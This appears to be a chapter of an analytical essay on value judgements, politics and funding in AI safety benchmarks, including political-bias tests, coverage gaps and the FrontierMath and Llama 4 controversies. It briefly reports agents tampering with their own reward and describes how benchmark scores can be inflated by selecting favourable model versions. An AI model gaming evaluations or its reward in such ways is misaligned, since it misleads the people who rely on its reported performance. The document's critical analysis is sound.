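Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that such choices arise well before the final verdict, for example when scientists classify their data. In one of her cases, pathologists re-examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risked exaggerating the danger, while leaving them out risked missing it. In the invented test above, accepting four half-correct answers would raise the score from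 36% to 44%, past the mark.

In her later work, Douglas accepted using values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not treating values as evidence. For example, a developer may demand more tests because a mistake could kill people, but its wish to launch soon is no reason to think the model is safe.

Defenders of value-free science reply that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that they should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The same finding may inform several decisions with different costs, so no single threshold could suit them all. This division of labour also has a democratic justification, since nobody elected the evaluators, and an official who sets a pass mark openly can answer for it to the public. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has still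 accepted that 10% is the right figure, and could be wrong about that too. More recently, Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can avoid the problem by hedging their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt.

The defenders seem to me largely right about pass marks, since an evaluator can report "18 of 50, with a range from 24% to 50%" and leave the choice of a 40% pass mark to somebody else. Grading is harder to separate from value judgements. The evaluator can publish the borderline answers and the score under both readings, but a busy official cannot revisit every choice in the test. The approach therefore reduces the value judgements that evaluators make for other people but does not eliminate them.

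### Can a standard admit its politics?

Governments often like standards because they can adopt them faster than laws and leave the details to specialists. In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, Solow-Niederman (2024) argues that AI standards are especially tempting because they seem to offer a neutral way to resolve disputes about values. She uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that people in particular institutions make these standards under political and economic pressures, and that their choices are neither objective nor neutral.

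This leads her to a dilemma. Standards often work as soft law, meaning rules that people follow although no law compels them. This works partly because standards appear to offer a single best method that anyone can apply anywhere. If a standard's makers admit that they chose between competing values, companies and governments that prefer other values have less reason to follow it. If the makers keep quiet, the standard may work better, but the people it affects can't contest choices they don't know about. Abdu and Jacobs add that this gives companies a motive to hide the politics of their evaluations.

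The seriousness of the dilemma depends on why people follow a standard. British drivers know that driving on the left is an arbitrary rule, but they obey it to avoid collisions. For the same reason, admitting that politics shaped a common file format would do little to discourage its use. But a developer gains nothing from matching its competitors' limits on dangerous answers unless customers or regulators reward it. Such a standard needs another source of authority. A fair procedure could provide one, much as elections lead people to accept a loss without believing that the winner was objectively correct.

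Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend standards as a tool for governing AI but acknowledge that standards involve trade-offs and are not a cure-all. They think careful institutional design and government support can make those trade-offs manageable. That is a reasonable answer to Solow-Niederman's dilemma if companies will follow a standard they regard as fair but mistaken. Some presumably will not, particularly when compliance is expensive, and a government that wants them to comply then has to pass a law.

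### Three meanings of neutral

The claim that no benchmark is neutral could mean at least three things. A test is *value-free* if people can build and use it without judging what matters. It is *impartial between parties* if they could swap places and it would treat them the same way. It is *procedurally fair* if its makers set the rules in advance, applied them to everyone and gave the people affected a chance to object.

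No safety benchmark is value-free, but one can still be impartial and procedurally fair. For example, a health ministry might bring together developers, doctors and patients, who agree that no more than 2% of a chatbot's answers about drug doses may be dangerous. The ministry could publish the rule a year in advance, keep the markers from knowing whose chatbot wrote each answer, and let any company appeal. The 2% limit would still be a value judgement. A company that failed could argue that the limit was too strict, but it could not reasonably complain that the ministry had rigged the test.

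Hardly anyone disputes the answers in an arithmetic test, but the test is still unfair if the organiser shows one company the questions early.

Impartiality also depends on which parties are being compared. The ministry's test may be impartial between companies, but if every question is in English, a chatbot could pass while giving dangerous answers to patients who write in Tamil. The claim that no benchmark is neutral is therefore true in the first sense of "neutral", at least for safety tests, but it is sometimes false in the other two senses, so we have to check each test.

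### The hard case of political bias

Political bias is hard to test for because the parties disagree about what equal treatment would be. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

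Trump's order gives three examples of the problem, each of a different kind. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, which is a factual error that people of any party can object to. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which fails a test of impartiality. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. This is a moral judgement, and probably a bad one, but it can't be proved false by checking facts.

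The neutrality principle is worded generally and would apply equally to a left-wing and a right-wing slant, but the ideology the order names and the examples it gives all concern one side. Abdu and Jacobs cite the order as one of several events that exposed politics already hidden in AI evaluation. A supporter could answer that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that a government should not pay for a product biased against some of its citizens. Those arguments justify requiring impartiality, but not naming only one side's ideas.

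OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias later that year. The timing alone does not show that the order prompted them. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
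- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of an issue
- refusing to answer without good reason

By this measure, an answer is even-handed if it avoids these faults. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, that figure makes bias look rarer than it is in political answers. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

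In *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic instead gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays arguing opposite sides of a dispute. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful and well argued. The evaluation separately recorded how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused. Refusal rates matter because a model that refused every request would treat both sides alike.

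| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The first four are too close for their order to mean much. One objection is that a Claude model graded other Claude models. Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, whose grades mostly matched, and released its questions and grading instructions so that others could try a different grader. The match is only limited reassurance, because both models may have learned the same idea of balance from similar training data.

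In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Perceived slant is good evidence of whether people will trust a chatbot, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts.

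The main difficulty with all these methods is that somebody has to decide which disputes are legitimate before writing the paired prompts, and the parties often disagree about that. Treating two sides alike makes sense for a dispute over tax rates, but equally persuasive essays on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead people. Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that complete political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can approximate it. Anthropic's test approximates neutrality between the main American political camps. It still depends on value judgments, and it was not designed to show whether a model is fair to, for example, a Green voter in Germany.

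The budget office's memo of December 2025 implemented the order and dropped the words "such as DEI", which made the neutrality principle itself more even-handed. It sets no compulsory bias test and no pass mark. Agencies *may* ask for the results of a vendor's bias tests, for instance on pairs of political prompts, if they decide the minimum documents are not enough. The Washington Examiner's headline, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*, omitted this qualification. The memo also does not explain what a vendor should do when truth-seeking and equal treatment conflict.

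By May 2026 the Department of Energy had set a firmer requirement. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, tells them to include a mandatory bias-testing plan when they buy AI systems. The letter mentions "prompt-pair bias analysis" as one form of independent testing, but it defines bias as systematic prejudice or unfairness in outcomes and connects this to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. A chatbot could do well on the prompt pairs by writing equally good essays for Republicans and Democrats, yet give worse advice about energy grants to people who write in Spanish.

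## Which risks do safety tests measure, and which do they leave out?

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 AI safety benchmarks by whether the people who test for safety are aware of a risk and whether researchers understand it from evidence. This gives a grid of four categories, known as the Rumsfeld matrix after the US defense secretary who talked about "known unknowns" in 2002.

| Category | Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
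|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented harms that testers already look for | 170 | ToxiGen, which measures toxic text with a set list of prompts |
| Known unknowns | Harms that testers expect but do not yet understand well | 33 | JADE, which searches for new ways around a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that researchers understand in theory or in other fields but safety testers overlook | 5 | CARNOVEL, which puts self-driving systems in unfamiliar conditions |
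| Unknown unknowns | Harms that nobody foresaw | 2 | LLMArena, which lets several models interact |

About 81% of the benchmarks therefore test for harms that were already familiar. Only 72 of the 210, or 34%, clearly state which risks they leave out. Some of the other 66% do so in part. AIR 2024, for example, says that its list of risks will need updating, but not which risks might lie outside the laws and company policies it is based on.

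Omissions in a safety test can mislead a buyer. For example, a benchmark of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) may use only one message per attempt. A buyer who doesn't know this could take a good score as evidence that the model would also withstand an hour of persuasion.

### Problems with the categories

The last category, unforeseen harms, is nearly empty partly because someone has to foresee a harm to write test items for it. The two exceptions are open-ended studies. In one of them, Perez and colleagues had language models write large numbers of tests and found behaviour they had not expected. If other researchers turned those discoveries into a fixed test, it would count as a known known. A count of two is therefore weak evidence of neglect. The amount of exploratory work done outside benchmarks, such as red teaming, would be a better measure, but the review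 did not set out to count that.

The coding is also inconsistent in places. Known knowns are supposed to be hazards that researchers have verified empirically, yet the category includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers are still forecasting whether chatbots would enable such attacks. WMDP fits the category only if "known" refers to the test's fixed questions instead of the hazard, and the review uses both meanings. The review classifies CARNOVEL as an unknown known because it tests models on unfamiliar data, but classifies GQA-OOD, which does the same, as a known known. One of the five unknown knowns is a 2017 paper on children's rights and data ethics, for which the coders marked several columns "not applicable".

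Yu and colleagues searched major conferences and a preprint library for papers with "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial" in the title or abstract. They coded the results in batches until no new patterns appeared, which took 160 benchmarks, and then continued to 210 as a check. This is a sensible way to discover what kinds of benchmark exist, but it doesn't show how common each kind is. The search was also broad enough to include WorldCuisines, a set of questions about food. The paper doesn't report how often its coders agreed.

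Some of the other counts depend less on judgement, because a reader can check them by opening the dataset. In 89% of the benchmarks the test data are fixed in advance, and in 68% each test is a single question and answer. These counts support the more modest conclusion that most safety benchmarks use prepared questions, one at a time.

### Other ways to count coverage

Another method is to start from a list of harms and look for tests that cover them. AIR 2024 compares its list, drawn from 8 regulations and 16 company policies, with three earlier benchmarks. The most comprehensive of the three covered 71% of the risk categories. The gaps included automated decision-making and discrimination against legally protected groups. The percentage has a clear meaning, but this method can only find gaps in testing for harms that regulations or company policies already name.

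Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at what developers and outsiders report. They collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Annotators scored the reporting on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
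- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A report scored 0 on a subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues scored developers on all seven subjects, including those the developers ignored. They found the third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it reported on bias. It evidently did not get zeros for the other six subjects, since the average could not then have been close to 3. The figures show that outsiders usually describe their work in detail when they study a subject, but not that they cover all seven subjects.

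Outsiders hardly cover labour, and only 15 of the developers' 186 release reports (8%) mention it. An outside researcher can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but can't reliably learn that way how many people labelled its training data, in which countries, or what they earned. This information usually stays unknown unless the developer publishes it.

The scores measure how much developers disclose, not how good their tests are. They also leave out whole areas of safety work. The study excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because they covered subjects like biosecurity. A developer could spend millions on testing whether its model helps people make pathogens and still score zero on all seven subjects. The low average is therefore a poor measure of how much safety testing developers do overall.

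In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) counted research papers instead of tests. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added others by following citations, and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where mislabelled or unusual data cause models to go wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward, and included the few papers on human extinction.

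The search terms probably affected this ranking. "Robust" is the usual word in papers about noisy data, so those papers were easy to find. The search did not include "bias", "fairness" or "privacy", which Yu and colleagues used. Two careful reviews of AI safety can therefore disagree about what the field studies because they define the field differently. By focusing on peer-reviewed work, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out most preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the discussion of extreme risks takes place.

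### Languages, images and sound

Safety datasets have multiplied. A survey by Röttger and colleagues, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, found that about 46% of the datasets it identified dated from 2023, and that another 15 appeared in the first two months of 2024. More datasets need not mean wider coverage, since more English jailbreak prompts, for example, would leave the same gaps. Eriksson and colleagues report that most AI benchmarks still address text, although many models now also handle images, sound and video. A harmful request that a text filter would catch may get through in an image, so a good score on written prompts is limited evidence about the safety of a model that also accepts images.

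Critics also say that benchmarks focus too narrowly on English, a complaint that *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists among the standard ones. Yu and colleagues' figures cannot show how large this gap is, because they considered only papers written in English and did not record each test's language. Their sample does include tests in Chinese, Korean, French and Swedish. Some of these, such as KoBBQ and French CrowS-Pairs, adapt English originals, which saves work and makes comparison easier but leaves out stereotypes that exist only in Korea or France unless the designers add them.

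Third-party testing also varies by a model's country of origin. Reuel and colleagues found that third parties mostly evaluated American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. Testers with limited time can reasonably start with the most widely used models, but a government that adopts a little-known local model may find that nobody outside the company that developed it has examined it.

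### Harms that one answer cannot show

Some harms build up over months of use. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish three levels of effect and argue that benchmarks address only the first. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, such as a false or insulting answer. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. A field test can show whether an AI summary is useful to the person who reads it. Measuring whether AI improves the quality of work, or how it changes different occupations, requires the kind of study economists and social scientists use to evaluate public programmes.

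For some harms, an evaluator can use results from a benchmark of single questions to calculate the risk over many conversations. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1% of conversations, and the failures are independent, somebody who has 200 conversations has about an 87% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

Tests that score replies one at a time can miss dependence. Suppose a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually stops seeing friends. Every reply might be kind, accurate and acceptable to any reasonable marker, so the test would find no failures however many replies it scored. To detect this harm, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot, since loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

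Tests of a model alone can miss harms that arise from how an institution uses it. For example, a welfare office might give its staff an AI system to check benefit claims. The system is right 95% of the time, and at first the staff catch most of its errors. A year later, they trust it and accept nearly everything it recommends. The model's benchmark score has not changed, but more people are losing benefits they are entitled to. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that even well-run model evaluations are not enough for harms of this kind. It recommends assessing the technology together with the organisation that uses it, and notes that the expertise this requires is often found outside AI companies.

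Benchmarks are even less able to measure effects on the labour market. A model that answers every question safely might still replace thousands of translators because it translates well. A developer could not measure this effect by testing its own model, because wages and employment depend on all the models on the market and on how employers use them.

These arguments concern what a method can detect, and Schwartz and colleagues offer no trial data on how large the undetected harms are. A defender of benchmarks could fairly reply that nobody expects a crash test to measure traffic congestion. That comparison works as long as someone else measures the harms that benchmarks leave out and readers of a "safety" score know that it doesn't cover them.

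### Why are there gaps?

The simplest explanation is that people test what is easy to measure. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models, and one said that sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the other subjects. Reports also covered sensitive content most consistently. Another interviewee complained that designing new methods took an enormous amount of time. Privacy and labour, which developers rarely report on, lack reliable methods of measurement.

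The decline in environmental reporting is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The average score was at least 2 out of 3 in the second and third quarters of 2022, but 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025. The 2022 figures come from only nine models, but the study also found declines among successive models from the same developers. Meta averaged 2.75 over its releases, while Anthropic and Mistral scored zero. Some computing providers won't say where their data centres are, which makes emissions harder to estimate, but a method that developers used in 2022 was presumably still available in 2025.

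One interviewee offered another reason, saying that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. Another said that the company downplayed bias because of the political climate. These remarks are more credible than most corporate explanations because they reflect badly on the speakers' own industry, but ten interviews cannot show how widespread the motive is. Secrecy could also have contributed. The environmental score gave credit for details about hardware and resource use, so a developer that stopped publishing them to keep them from competitors would have lost points even if it was not worried about its image.

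Testers may also concentrate on the harms they expect to be most severe. This could explain why developers cooperate with governments on biosecurity while publishing almost nothing on labour. It doesn't explain why toxic language gets more attention than privacy, since a leaked medical record can do more damage than an insult. An interviewee suggested that companies focus on toxicity because it harms the companies themselves, by threatening their reputation, and because their risk management already covers it.

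Others point to money. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* reports an argument that AI safety is best understood as a well-funded and well-connected community that increasingly sets the terms of debate. If its funding determined which benchmarks researchers write, we would expect a large share of them to deal with catastrophe. Yet Yu and colleagues' sample contains more than a dozen tests of bias and stereotypes, and few that deal only with weapons or hacking. The explanation may still hold for tests inside companies and governments, which that sample mostly misses. (Who writes and pays for tests is the subject of the next section.)

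Researchers' backgrounds seem to influence which risks they study, at least in academic work. The clusters that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found in the literature largely follow existing branches of machine learning, such as classification, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and defence against attacks. Somebody trained to make classifiers work with noisy data already has the skills to write a paper on that problem, but would need to conduct interviews and understand employment law to study data labellers.

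Regulation may also influence which risks developers test. One interviewee said that developers often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". But policymakers disagree about what safety includes. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, which concentrated on mass casualties and other very large harms. SB 1047 would have been binding, unlike the Blueprint, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The European Union's list of systemic risks now gives developers a legal reason to test for some harms before others.

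The evidence so far consists mostly of interviews and trends, and several of these causes could produce the same trend. Studies of particular changes could better distinguish the causes.

| Explanation | A change to study | What we would expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of measurement | A free and reliable tool appears for a neglected harm | Tests for that harm multiply without new money or laws |
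| Expected severity | Experts revise their view of how bad a harm could be | Testing follows, even where measurement is difficult |
| Funding | Similar applicants narrowly win or narrowly miss a grant | Only the winners move towards the funder's preferred risks |
| Backgrounds | A team hires from another field on the same budget | Its tests extend to harms which that field studies |
| Legal demand | A law covers some harms or developers and not others | Testing increases only where the law applies |

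In practice, these changes often happen at the same time. A new law may lead a government to pay for tools and companies to hire lawyers, so a rise in testing after the law would not by itself show that legal pressure was the cause. Comparing developers just above and just below a law's size threshold would be more convincing, because both could use the same tools. An easier way to test why environmental reporting declined is to look at developers that still publish their hardware details. They should have kept reporting emissions if secrecy caused the decline, but many of them should have stopped if embarrassment did.

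### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Researchers disagree about which gaps in safety testing to fill first. Some want to prioritise catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. Others emphasise harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

The argument for testing rare disasters more than their frequency suggests starts with expected harm, or probability multiplied by damage. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and another kills about 200 people every year. The first has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, five times that of the second, even though it would kill nobody in most centuries. Yu and colleagues accept this reasoning, writing that a frequent but mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophe.

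Another argument is that some harms may be impossible to correct after release. If a chatbot often gives bad tax advice, users will complain and the developer can fix it. Society may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic, so it has to find the danger before release. This seems to me the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on an exact probability. But it assumes that frequent harms will come to light on their own, and some don't. A woman rejected by a biased hiring system sees only the rejection and can't compare her treatment with that of the men who applied. Tests before release need to cover harms like this too.

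The expected toll, by contrast, depends heavily on the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows. If the chance of the first disaster is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, its expected toll falls to 10 deaths a year, and the everyday hazard's toll is then 20 times as large as the disaster's. Tests cannot settle which figure is right. When a model gives no dangerous answer in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 500 clean trials the true rate could still be 0.6%, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Even that would only limit the estimated rate of dangerous answers, most of which do not lead to a disaster. Evaluators of extreme risks therefore usually test whether a model *could* help with an attack and leave the probability of an attack to judgement.

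In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected to how governments and companies were setting priorities. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies technology together with the people and organisations around it, could limit both current and potential dangers. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics could accept much of this argument, because whether a model's advice leads to an attack also depends on laboratories, suppliers and police.

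In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objected to a wider definition of safety. He called it absurd to put the survival of civilisation in the same category as the number of women in headscarves in generated pictures of car mechanics, and thought the confusion of terms benefited people preoccupied with diversity. His example is chosen to look trivial, and the comparison would have been harder to mock if he had used a system that wrongly denies someone a job or a benefit. But he has a point about labels, because if one word covers everything, a company can advertise its spending on safety without revealing that the money went to the cheapest problems. Reporting each kind of risk separately would prevent this, even if people disagree about what "safety" means.

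Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh try to bring the two sides together. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers with other concerns, misleads the public about the field and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. They propose a broad definition, in line with the safety engineering of aircraft and medicines, but stress that existential risk is still important. The 383 papers they reviewed show that research on AI safety is wider than the public debate suggests. Most of that breadth, however, is in technical subjects such as noisy data and the control of agents, so it does little to address concerns about discrimination or the treatment of data labellers. Funders also cannot decide what to support next from the variety of past research.

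Other attempts have been more practical. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, acknowledge that different priorities have led to conflict between the groups but find significant overlap in the outcomes they want. Some work plainly serves both groups, such as a method that stops users from talking a model out of its restrictions, which protects against its use for harassment as well as for weapons.

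Cooperation is harder where both sides need the same scarce resource, such as a government institute's budget or a few weeks of pre-release access to a model. An institute that spends those weeks testing for pathogen risks has no time left to test for hiring bias. Many of the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found do not involve this conflict, because filling them requires disclosure, not more testing. A company could publish what it pays its data labellers without taking any time from the biologists who test its models for weapons risks.

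## Who writes, pays for and publicises the tests?

Most people first hear how well a new model performs from the company that built it. The company's announcement usually includes benchmark scores, which journalists and buyers then repeat. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) studied which scores companies choose by collecting every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Seven of the developers were Western, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and four were Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Together they mentioned 231 different benchmarks.

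### What developers advertise

Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most common, AIME 2025, comes from a mathematics competition for American high-school students and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, while the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. Two announcements therefore often have few tests in common. Some of this variety is harmless, because the sample includes models that make images, sound or video, which need different tests from models that write code.

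Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was written to help researchers study how people can supervise a model whose answers even experts struggle to check. It is now the most popular benchmark among Western developers. *A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026) notes that OpenAI's web page for GPT-5 promised "expert-level intelligence" and displayed the model's GPQA Diamond score. The same page gave results on an in-house benchmark called "economically important tasks", which outsiders could not rerun unless OpenAI released it.

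Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for bias, harmful behaviour or security in any of the announcements, although SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, was among the ten most popular benchmarks. They left out system and model cards, where developers usually report safety results, because they wanted to know how companies advertise capabilities to the public. Their study therefore cannot show which safety tests companies run internally or report only in those cards.

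The study also looked at where the authors of the benchmarks work. The table leaves out non-profits, governments and independent authors.

| Benchmarks mentioned by | Authors in industry | Authors in academia | Industry, 2025 benchmarks only | Academia, 2025 benchmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 43.9% | 39.0% | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% | 64.5% | 27.9% |
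| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Government employees made up 0.4% of the authors. These percentages are shares of individual authors, so a benchmark with 50 authors counts as much as 50 benchmarks with one author each. "Industry" also includes firms that do not build leading models, such as Scale AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and has a testing partnership with the US government.

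A better measure of self-testing is the number of benchmarks that developers helped to write and then used on their own models, which was 36, or about 16% of the total. OpenAI made ten of the benchmarks that it mentioned. By the study's dates, developers helped to write roughly three in ten of the benchmarks published in 2025 and one in ten of the older ones. Baack and colleagues take this as a sign that independent benchmarks are in decline. That may be right, but they have only one year of announcements. Companies may always have promoted their own tests while the tests were new and dropped them later, in which case any single year would show the same pattern.

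The announcements are also weak evidence that criticism does little to make a benchmark less popular. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report. But the exam was new that year and its use was still spreading, so many of those mentions would have come late in the year anyway. A comparison with similar new benchmarks that nobody had criticised would be more informative.

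### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take a research mathematician hours or days to solve. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

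In January 2025 *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the omission widely known. Its author wrote that the mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements to keep their problems from leaking, and that most had probably assumed only Epoch would use them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

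- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a separate test.
- Epoch could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and received this only shortly before the o3 announcement.

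The two accounts differ over why the mathematicians did not know about the funding. Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funder's identity or its access to data. According to the later statement, Epoch had been free to tell them that *an* AI company was paying. Both can be true, but then the contract explains only why Epoch did not name OpenAI. Epoch was at fault for telling some contributors about the funding and not others.

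None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Some critics suspected that it had trained o3 on the problems, and its promise not to do so was only verbal, which added to the suspicion. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development at all. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

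Commenters on the post also pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any of 300 problems. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically score close to 30%, and the developer can publish that score. The developer can also use the test during development, keeping only the changes that raise the score. Luck of this kind could not explain a rise from 2.0% to 25.2%. But using the test in these ways would give OpenAI an unfair advantage over rivals who could not see the problems, even if it kept its promise.

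Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they start work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the current version, says that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. That version, released in June 2026, corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors. Keeping problems secret makes it harder to train on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes the way FutureHouse did in Humanity's Last Exam.

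Epoch AI's newer benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, avoids some of these difficulties. No human has solved its problems, so there were no solutions to leak when it was released. Developers pay to use the computer programs that check each proposed solution, but Epoch has committed to giving every buyer the same access and none exclusive rights. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the charity Schmidt Sciences funded the pilot and an editorial board reviews the problems.

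### Llama 4

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Branford and Kraft, who quote him, call this an admitted manipulation, but a former executive cannot make an admission for the company. His remarks are still serious evidence, since he held a senior post at Meta, but they do not show who chose the models or how much difference the choice made. In these remarks, he did not accuse Meta of training on the test questions.

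The practice he described can mislead readers even if every score is accurate. If one version of a model gets 80% in coding and 60% in mathematics, and another gets the reverse, a company could advertise 80% in both, even though no customer could get a model that does that well in both. Naming the version behind each score would solve most of the problem. Google also raised its MMLU score by using 32 lines of reasoning, but it labelled the score to show this.

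### Who pays the evaluators

Good evaluations are expensive, and the companies that build the models have both the money and an interest in the results. They can also influence tests in other ways, such as through seats on standards committees. Epoch AI is a useful example because it publishes a good deal about its income. Its page *Our Funding* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including evaluations of Google DeepMind's and xAI's models in 2025. The page also lists advice to the European Union's AI Office and the British government, which means Epoch advises governments about an industry that provides part of its income.

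Most of Epoch's money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The total is roughly 96% of the large donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Only about $3.4 million of the total has a stated purpose, such as tracking data centres, so Epoch appears to be free to choose most of its projects. But an organisation that depends so heavily on one donor has to consider what that donor will want to renew, even if the donor never asks for anything.

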